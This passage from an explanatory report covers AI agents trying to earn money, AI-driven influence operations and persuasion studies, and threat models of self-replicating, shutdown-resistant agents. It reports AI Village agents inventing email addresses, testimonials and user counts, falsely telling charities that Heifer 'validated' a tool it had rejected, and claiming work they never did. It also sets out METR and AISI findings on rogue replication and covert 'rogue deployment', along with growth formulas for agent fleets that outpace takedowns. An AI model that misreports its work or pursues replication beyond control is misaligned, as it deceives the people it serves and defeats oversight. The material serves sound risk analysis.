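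The average comes to about $46,000 per account, enough to run an average iLands agent for about 550 years. But payouts of this kind go to accounts with an audience, so an agent must build one before it receives its first payment. X has made that harder by blocking most uninvited automated replies. The lawsuit also shows that a platform can contest money it has already paid, which may be a problem for an operator who has spent it on computing.

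### Two fundraisers at AI Village

AI Village provides the best record of agents trying to raise money in public, because its organisers publish what the agents did, including the embarrassing parts. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Sage, a non-profit, runs it. In 2025, four agents tried to raise as much as they could for a charity of their choice. Each had its own computer, and they worked for about two hours a day over 30 days, sharing a chat room with members of the public.

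The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. That is $1,984 in about 60 hours, or about $33 an hour for the team and a little over $8 per agent, before paying for models, computers or staff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the effective work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. OpenAI's o1 was supposed to handle Reddit, but the site suspended it for being a bot.

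People helped the agents a good deal. The organisers replaced weaker models during the run and told the agents to do something else when they spent too long writing progress reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once drafted a thank-you email to donors, made up an address to send it to, and tried to debug the failure until a human pointed out that the address did not exist. Visitors to the chat, however, took up the agents' time with requests for travel plans, video games and an OnlyFans page.

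A year later the organisers repeated the exercise with stronger models, for a similar number of hours, to raise money for Doctors Without Borders. The agents built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, and raised about a quarter as much as the first time.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Public allowed in the chat | Yes | No |
| Followers on Twitter/X | Hundreds | Barely 10 |
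| Model running that account | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 |

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop in donations mainly to a loss of human interest. Spectators were the biggest source of donations in 2025, but in 2026 they could no longer join the chat. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by then. The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which do not donate. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

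AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that the agents made 29 campaign pages and had 17 donors. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), writes in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that they were also handicapped by the human administrators' strict rule restricting unsolicited outreach to people. The rule kept the 2026 agents from the kind of outreach that the iLands agents were about to do on a large scale.

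Too many things changed between the two years to say how much each mattered, and Tekofsky does not try to. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that a more capable model will automatically earn more. The models had become better at building websites, but the donations had depended on people caring whether the agents succeeded.

Neither fundraiser directly tested whether agents could cover their own running costs, because the money went to the charities. Donors may have given more readily to a cause such as fighting malaria than they would have to keep a chatbot running.

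### About 300 emails and one rejected tool

The rule on outreach followed an incident in 2025, when four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, only a few dozen emails reached anybody because the models had invented most of the addresses. Most of the 300 contained errors or fabrications.

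The worst of these false claims was about the charity Heifer International. The agents were trying to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and one had built a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits. Heifer politely declined the tool twice, in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that Heifer must have reviewed the tool in order to reject it, and told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. In later emails to other charities, agents claimed that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus made this claim too, although its notes recorded the rejection.

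In the other campaign, for a daily word puzzle, most of the Claude models were fairly accurate at first but began making things up after five to ten emails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet included testimonials from fictional teachers and invented user numbers. GPT-5 sent only seven emails, which had some of the same faults, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones.

The organisers found no stated intention to deceive in the models' written reasoning. Whether an agent meant to deceive hardly matters to someone deciding whether to buy from it. Inventing customers helps sales until a buyer checks, and these models did it with no money at stake. The episode is also a reason to distrust agents' statements about their own finances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once reported nonexistent outreach emails and web pages for its online store until a fan wrote to point this out.

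On Christmas Day 2025, the agents were working on a goal set by a person, which was to do random acts of kindness. They decided to send thank-you notes to strangers and chose the recipients themselves, including Rob Pike, a well-known programmer. Willison, who investigated the incident, calls the result spam. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

### Conway, TEE_HEE and control of the keys

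An agent with an income may still need its operator to pay its bills. Conway, which launched its "automaton" project in 2026, offers to remove that dependence by letting agents pay for their own computing. Liss describes it as giving AIs the ability to buy computing power, replicate and improve without humans in charge. But the agents still need a source of money. If an operator deposits $500 in an agent's wallet, the agent can pay for its own server for months without a single customer, and it would look self-supporting from outside.

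An audit of an agent's income would have to separate customers' payments from the operator's deposits, transfers between related wallets and token sales. It would also have to count bills that someone else pays among the agent's costs. The agent could fund its own growth by reinvestment only if it still had a surplus after these adjustments.

TEE_HEE, an agent that appeared on X in 2024, dealt with the narrower problem of proving that only the software controls an account and its wallet. Its makers, from Nous Research and the Teleport/Flashbots team, cited Truth Terminal as an agent that could not prove this, because anyone with the password can post in its name. Promising to forget the password does not help, since nobody can verify that the promise was kept.

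The makers solved this by running the agent inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter it. They gave the program an email account with no recovery options, and it changed the password to one it had generated. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, switched the account to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session. Without these steps, a person could have got back in by clicking "forgot password". Securing the wallet was simpler because the program could generate the key inside the hardware and never release it.

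Outsiders can check the arrangement through remote attestation. Just after the program changes the X account's password, the hardware signs a certificate containing the account's name and a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can build the published code, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. If the hashes match, and the hardware is as secure as its manufacturer claims, the people who set up the account no longer had its password or the key to its wallet when the certificate was signed.

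This is strong evidence about control, far better than an operator's word. It proves that the published code was running, but not that the code leaves any interesting decisions to the model. A sealed program that posted greetings from a fixed list every half hour could produce an equally valid certificate. TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes because people had programmed its timer that way.

The language model ran elsewhere, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers. The makers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to do this faithfully. Someone there could in theory have replaced the model's answer with their own message, and the sealed program would have posted it.

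The makers also limited the experiment to seven days, after which the program would reveal the credentials so that a human could recover the account. As they point out, they could also stop it sooner by shutting down the single machine it ran on. The hardware kept them from spending TEE_HEE's ether, but they still had to pay for the electricity.

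## How far AI accounts change opinions

The AI Village agents raised little money in 2026, mainly because few people were paying attention to them. Lack of attention limits political influence in much the same way. In experiments, AI models change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do, provided people take the time to talk with them. The effect nearly disappears when a chatbot adds its arguments while people are using it for everyday tasks. Investigators have documented many social media accounts run with AI's help, but they mostly report followers, likes and shares, which cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

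### Reach, persuasion and apparent consensus

An account's *reach* is the number of real people who see its posts. A platform can measure this from its viewing logs, after removing fake accounts. Outsiders can usually see only follower and like counts, and the account's operator can fake both.

*Persuasion* is a change in what people think as a result of seeing an account's posts. To measure it, researchers need to randomly assign people to see the posts or not, then ask both groups the same questions, preferably again some months later.

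*Apparent consensus* is what people believe about each other's opinions. Suppose 40 people comment on canal tolls, 10 of them in favor of abolishing the tolls, and an operator then adds 60 AI personas who all favor abolition. Visible support rises from 25% to 70%, although no real person has changed their mind. Someone who likes the tolls might then keep quiet or adopt what looks like the majority view. Researchers could measure the effect on perceived opinion by randomly assigning people to see the discussion with or without the personas, then asking them what share of the public wants abolition.

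The effect of a campaign on a whole population depends on both reach and persuasion:

average change = share of people reached × average change among those reached

If a message shifts its readers' opinions by 13 points on a 100-point scale but reaches one person in a thousand, it shifts the population's average opinion by 0.013 points.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The median length of the conversations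 about policy was 14 minutes.

The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second round after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
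|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the size of the opinion shift better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims.

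In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Participants also had little to lose by donating, since the money came from a small, unexpected bonus.

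Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

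### Eight weeks of covert argument

In Hackenburg's experiments, people were paid to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it covertly argues with them. They built a chatbot, gave registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for another eight weeks.

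One group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also translated these results into a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes may be zero, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect either. If the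 shift is real, it could decide a close referendum.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They paid each participant to have at least 80 conversations over the eight weeks, but on average only two or three of those conversations mentioned basic income.

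Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the 40% who never saw a mention did not change their views, the average effect on the others was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing, at most once per session, which evidently has much less effect than a whole conversation about it.

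The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions right after it. In a side experiment, the same chatbot gave people a positive view of social media, and the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 within three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.22, still six times the effect of the covert arguments.

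Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. Their study is good evidence for this when the chatbot is an assistant that has to wait for a relevant moment in the conversation to bring up an issue. An account on X can post about an issue such as basic income at any time, but its readers can scroll past the post.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

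A University of Zurich team came closer to testing AI accounts under real conditions, without the consent of the people it experimented on. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted, so the accounts were semi-autonomous.

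The team compared three kinds of AI comment. Some were generic replies to the post. Others were personalised using a second model's guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The rest came from a model the team had trained on comments that previously earned deltas. The team's draft reported that personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by human users. These figures are the source of the widely repeated claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

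The claim that the AI comments were more persuasive than human ones depends on a weak comparison. The team used the forum's ordinary comments as its baseline, which include jokes, afterthoughts and replies that arrived too late for the poster to read. It did not randomly assign some posts to human writers with the same instructions and time. A careful human who answered every post at length would probably also have beaten that average. A delta is also a public courtesy from somebody who came to the forum to hear counterarguments, and it does not show whether the new opinion lasted. The comparison between generic and personalised comments is more reliable, because the team assigned posts to the AI versions at random. It suggests that profiling the users made almost no difference.

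The experiment's ethical problems were more serious than its statistical ones. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In its prompt, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish, so other researchers cannot reanalyse the results against a better baseline.

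### From conversations to feeds

An account that posts to a feed lacks most of what made AI persuasive in conversation. Participants in Hackenburg's study spent a median of 14 minutes talking with the AI, and it could answer each person's objections. A post gets a few seconds of attention and has the same wording for everyone. The AI also lost its advantage over the best debaters when its messages were cut to about 50 words, roughly the length of a social media post.

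Hackenburg's participants heard arguments for a proposal the researchers assigned, whether or not they already supported it, whereas people on social media largely choose whom to follow and may already agree with most of the accounts they see. The posts around an AI account's message may also contradict it.

AI accounts can turn some of their posts into conversations by replying to people, as the Zurich accounts did. The AI's side of a conversation is cheap, so the main limit is human attention. Suppose that a campaign in a country of 50 million voters wants to have a 14-minute conversation with one voter in 200. It has to find 250,000 people who want to talk, and the conversations would take about 58,000 hours of their time. If each conversation had the 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average opinion in the country would move by about 0.06 points, and by about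 0.01 once the effect had faded to 1.9 points.

Labelling messages as AI-generated may offer less protection than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not reduce the messages' persuasive effect. They also point out that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more.

### The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli accounts

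In September 2026, The New York Times published an investigation into groups that used AI agents to run fake accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, US officials said that agents built on Chinese open-source models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Officials and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in Iran and China and to two private Israeli firms. According to Israelinfo's Russian-language summary, these first attempts were described as still crude.

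The Iranian accounts are the best-documented state-backed accounts. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) describes AI-created accounts that posed as ordinary Americans, posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. A network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) matches so closely that it is almost certainly the same one. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, which had about 79,400 followers.

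Meta, however, attributes the network's activity to people in Iran, who used fake personas to manage meme accounts. It says only that some of the content was AI-generated and does not mention agents. US officials may have evidence that Meta did not have or did not publish, but public evidence does not establish that software ran these accounts from start to finish. In either version, people in Iran chose the target and the politics. The follower count shows that the memes attracted an audience, but neither source reports how many Americans saw a given post or whether anybody's opinion changed.

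The public details on the Chinese campaign are thinner. ChinaTechNews reports only that it experimented with the same basic approach.

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used AI agents to comment on posts about the coming Israeli election. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that it bought 10,000 social media accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The company chose the subject, and the agents wrote and posted comments both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sellek said the comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. He had a reason to play down their effect, since he also maintained that the operation was defensive research. ChinaTechNews reports that Meta detected and removed most of the accounts.

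Meta describes a larger operation run by an Israeli company it does not name. The operation probably worked for several clients in different countries, and had 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. The operators set up pages that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists, then had clusters of automated accounts write relevant comments under the pages' posts. They called this arrangement "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed the Instagram side of the network, but that number is hard to interpret because the operation was partly meant to make its pages look more popular than they were.

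### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* quotes the company as saying that 200 of them were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Those 200 accounts argued that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid. X did not explain what the other accounts were doing.

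X also said little about how the accounts worked. It called them bots, but TechRadar found no details of who ran them, what tied them to China or how many people saw their posts. The number of accounts X removed is also unclear. X said that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, and most reports inferred from this that all 200,000 were gone. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study of Russian and Chinese operations by the contractor Two Six Technologies, counted only 5,000 to 11,000 inauthentic accounts active on X for each country. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of X's 200,000 were dormant or were sending spam that the contractor did not count as influence.

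In June, OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) described a group, probably in China, that prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write posts in the voices of various Americans. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that the group also requested comic strips about electricity prices, and that likely fake accounts then posted them on X. People therefore chose the subject and used AI to write and illustrate the material. OpenAI found that the campaign gained little traction, and its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate."

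In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who used to analyse influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that X may have found part of the same network. Her rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and she cites Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience. She also worries that politicians will use 200 fake accounts to dismiss the many real Americans who object to data centres.

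Her main precedent is from 2022, when Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. People can see posts without liking them, but the lack of likes makes a large effect unlikely. X has released nothing comparable about the 200,000 accounts.

### How far the content spread

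Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) rates influence operations that used its model Claude on the Breakout Scale, which runs from content confined to one community on one platform (Category One) to wide public exposure (Category Six). The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it persuades people.

Anthropic traced one operation to a French advertising agency, which used Claude to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The articles appeared on some 70 invented news sites, each with its own account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts added comments. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because the content drew little engagement and did not spread beyond the network.

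A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four with much less novel technology. An operator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, which a local radio station broadcast every day. In Anthropic's cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media, which already had an audience.

A third case shows how little a view count may mean. A Turkish company sold a platform for managing about 1,000 fake accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. Users could choose how many artificial views to give a target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views, but Anthropic could not verify them.

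### The argument about AI swarms

So far, the known operations have mostly used AI to do the work of older fake accounts more cheaply. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that the next generation will be fundamentally different. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

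Schroeder and colleagues argue that a persona with a memory is harder to ignore than an older bot that repeats one slogan, because it can spend months discussing football or childcare before it mentions an election. A swarm of these personas can map who talks to whom, find receptive communities and join them, writing in each community's slang about its concerns. The agents can then try different versions of a message and share the ones that get a response with the rest of the swarm. The researchers imagine a swarm running millions of these small tests.

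The last step is synthetic consensus, in which the same view appears in many communities at once, from people who seem unconnected. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people follow what their peers seem to think more than they follow evidence, so each reader gives the view more weight than a single operator's opinion deserves. Some readers then repeat it, which makes the consensus partly real. If this is right, a swarm can change opinions without winning any arguments, and the weak results for covert persuasion would be poor evidence of how much influence a swarm has.

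Real operations provide evidence for parts of this sequence.

| Step | What investigators have found | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent personas | Meta found fake Russian-run analysts with matching AI-generated photos, videos, biographies and research papers | Thousands of personas that each stay convincing for months |
| Infiltration | Meta found Iranian-run personas in African activists' groups; Anthropic found a cloned activist's account talking to his contacts in Iran | Agents that map networks and choose communities themselves |
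| Adaptation | Meta found automated comments that fitted the posts they appeared under | Swarms that test messages and improve them without human help |
| Synthetic consensus | Meta and Anthropic found fake accounts that made pages and posts look popular | Readers who misjudge public opinion as a result and change their own |

Paid promotion did not necessarily attract a large audience. The fake Russian analysts belonged to an invented think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its operators spent about $6,400 on advertising and ended up with about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram, or at least $16 per follower.

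Some operators have evidently wanted to know whether their campaigns change opinions. Meta describes a campaign by ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state, that promoted favourable articles about the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev to Americans while distributing surveys asking whether they viewed him positively. Meta does not report the answers, which would not show the campaign's effect unless the operators compared people who had seen the articles with similar people who had not.

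Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and acknowledge the precedent that most challenges their argument. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run fake accounts, targeted Americans on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI removes. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a survey about candidates would not measure.

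People who doubt that swarms will have large effects can read the same precedent differently. If the operation failed because few people outside a small group saw its posts, making posts cheaper to write would not fix that. Two Six Technologies found that Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026, while the cost of producing text fell sharply. It also found that the accounts' operators were recycling old accounts rather than widely using AI agents to create new ones. This is evidence against an imminent surge in new personas, though fewer and better posts could still be more persuasive.

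The doubters' evidence is limited because it comes from operations that were detected. A swarm that blended in well enough to change opinions might also have escaped detection by Meta, X and OpenAI. Past failures therefore don't rule out a successful swarm, but they are a reason to ask for audience data before assuming that the next 200,000 accounts are changing opinions.

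## Threat models that run from a funded account to loss of control

Some researchers worry more about agents that nobody can switch off than about networks of fake accounts that an operator can switch off. They cite Truth Terminal and aixbt as early signs of such agents. To become one, a popular account would still have to turn its audience into money it can spend, buy computing power with that money, and stay online when people try to stop it. Operators and fans did most of this for the agents that became rich. There is little evidence that an agent can do all of it alone, although much of the evidence dates from 2025 and models have improved quickly since.

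### Three models, by who holds the goal

An *operator* may use agents for fraud or politics, as in the influence campaigns described earlier. The operator picks the victims or the candidate, pays the bills and keeps any proceeds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also considers people who deliberately release AI worms, which are agents that break into computers and copy themselves there. Someone who releases a worm chooses its goal but may be unable to stop it, so this threat model can end in loss of control too.

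A *popular agent*, such as Truth Terminal, has a persona and perhaps a stated aim. Its operator and followers keep it running because they like it or profit from it.

A *rogue agent* runs outside anyone's control, but a person may have given it its goal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that pay for their own operation and need no continuing human participation. It assumes that a developer wrote the goal, such as earning steady revenue. Somebody could set that goal, launch the agent and lose interest.

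Qu and colleagues divide the path to such an agent into four levels. At the first, a sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it by ending a process or revoking its credentials. At the second, the agent covers its own costs, but the company hosting it can still shut it down. At the third, it runs copies of itself in several places, so shutting one down leaves the others running. At the fourth, it also revises its own code and strategy as conditions change. Becoming rich therefore moves an agent up one level at most, and only if it can spend the money.

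The paper calls Truth Terminal a partial form of such an agent and describes it as managing a cryptocurrency wallet. But Ayrey managed the wallet and could turn the model off, so Truth Terminal was at the lowest level of the paper's scale, regardless of what its tokens were worth.

The table sets out what each model needs and how good the evidence is for each link.

| Link | Operator using agents | Popular agent | Rogue agent |
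|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Needed for politics, optional for fraud. Fake accounts have gained followers, with little sign of changed opinions | Essential. Truth Terminal had about 250,000 followers | Optional |
| Spendable money | The operator's own, or the victims' | Gifts and donations, which people hold for the agent | It must earn or steal the money. No good evidence that an agent has lived on its earnings for long |
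| Computing power | The operator rents it | The operator or a foundation rents it | It must rent or take it. Models have rented servers in tests |
| Persistence | The operator replaces what platforms remove | People restart it | It must withstand shutdowns alone. Models were weak at this in 2025 tests |

Operators and popular agents can skip the hardest steps because a person supplies the bank account and legal identity. That person can also be sued. It is doubtful that anyone could be held liable for a rogue agent. The law and economics professor Gillian Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, points out that an injured customer may never find whoever launched the agent. Even if the customer does, courts rarely hold people responsible for things they could not have anticipated.

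A profitable agent that appears to have no owner may still have one. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies of an agent share a wallet with their developer or give the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent copies do, because the developer profits from them. In such cases, investigators who traced the money would find a person receiving it.

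### METR on rogue replication

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the term *rogue replication* for the last column of the table. It means that AI systems can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut them down. In the version that starts from a funded account, an agent earns income, buys computing power, and uses the surplus to run more copies, which also earn income. METR treats this ability as one of two precursors to a serious risk of AI takeover. The other is the ability to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. If models have neither, METR considers the risk of takeover low, though it allows for other routes.

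In November 2025, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely within the next six months. It was assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 42 minutes. A deliberately aggressive projection of the trend put that task length at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought even 20 hours would fall short of what rogue replication requires, because the agent would need to carry out far more complex operations reliably while fraud teams and police tried to catch it. Agents also tended to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. For example, some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

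That forecast covered the months to May 2026, which have now passed. It assumed the trend would continue and relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. It is now best read as a description of what a rogue agent would need to be good at.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the component skills directly with RepliBench, published in 2025. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying model weights (the numerical files that make up a model) out of a secure system, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The five models tested could rent cloud computing but struggled to pass identity checks and create lasting setups. AISI cautions that a model that passes every task might still fail to combine the skills, although one that fails the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found several of the skills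 improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

Being able to self-replicate also doesn't mean a model is inclined to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that agents have already attempted to copy themselves in controlled evaluations. But in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, from January 2026, the law firm CMS summarised AISI's findings as showing no evidence yet of models doing so spontaneously.

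METR's more recent *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the motive arises because developers train models to pursue a solution by whatever means they can find, including extra computing power. Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes METR as expecting such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

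An agent that starts inside an AI company needs no followers, customers or wallet, because the company has already paid for the computers it runs on. This makes the route through a social media account look less important to loss of control as a whole. Evidence about one route also does not transfer to the other, since an agent that can hide on its developer's servers may still be unable to sell a $20 research brief.

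### How fast a self-funding agent could multiply

Suppose each copy of an agent earns r a month, costs c a month to run and costs s to set up. Then N copies have a monthly surplus of N × (r − c), which pays for N × (r − c) ÷ s new ones. Dividing by N gives the fleet's monthly growth rate:

growth = (r − c) ÷ s

If each agent earns $300 a month, costs $200 a month to run and costs $500 to set up, its monthly surplus of $100 covers a fifth of a new agent, so the fleet grows 20% a month. If the fleet reinvests continuously, it doubles in about 3.5 months (the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, divided by 0.2). A single agent would start more slowly, because it needs five months to save $500 for its first copy.

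Growth is very sensitive to income once income is close to cost. The table keeps the other two figures the same.

| Monthly income per copy | Monthly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 20% | 3.5 months |
| $250 | 10% | 6.9 months |
| $220 | 4% | 17 months |
| $200 | 0% | Never |

With no income, an agent lasts for its savings divided by c. At $200 a month, $2,000 keeps one copy online for ten months.

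*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a simulation that shows both cases. The software runs a fleet of servers that distribute videos and pay their rent in bitcoin. It uses fixed rules, not a language model. Twice a day, each server checks its funds, and the rules determine whether it extends its lease, pays for a new server or, if it is nearly out of time, sends its remaining bitcoin to another server. The researchers ran the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server rental market.

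In one run, the fleet started with €10,000 and had no income. It grew to 33 servers, adding new ones only in the first 25 days, and the last server expired on day 153. At a rent of €98 for 30 days, the same money would have kept a single server online for about 3,060 days, or more than eight years. Thirty-three servers that each last 90 days, the median lifespan in the run, use 2,970 server-days, nearly the same total. Copying spent the savings faster and added nothing to them. The fleet grew rapidly in the first month despite having no income, so a growing number of copies is no evidence that an agent supports itself.

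In the other run, an income kept roughly 40 to 80 servers going for 510 days. But the researchers supplied that income and set it at ten times the rent because about half the payments failed to arrive in the simulated network. They leave open where a real fleet would find paying users. Whoever controls the code also controls the fleet, because every server checks for new code once a minute and installs it.

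### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the hundredth copy earns as much as the first. If customers will spend a total of $30,000 a month on whatever the agents sell, 100 copies can earn $300 each, but 150 copies can earn only $200 each, and at that point growth stops.

It also assumes that nobody shuts any copies down. If platforms and hosting companies remove a share d of the copies each month, the growth rate becomes:

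growth = (r − c) ÷ s − d

In the $300 example, the fleet stops growing if one copy in five disappears each month. Qu and colleagues describe the same condition as a race in which an agent persists only if it makes new copies faster than others can take them down. An average loss rate understates the danger to the fleet, because copies that rely on the same model company could all stop at once. Seizure of its funds is worse for the agent than a ban, because it loses the savings that would have paid for replacements.

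The hardest figure to estimate is r. Qu and colleagues cite a user who said an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. That is well above $300 a month, but it is self-reported, covers only one week, and comes with no report of the agent's costs. A second agent publishing another 2,000 posts would compete for the same readers. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent delivered acceptable work 2.5% of the time. Newer agents probably do better, but most agents that have publicly tried to earn their own running costs have reported having no customers. If r is zero, the growth rate is negative whatever the price of computing.

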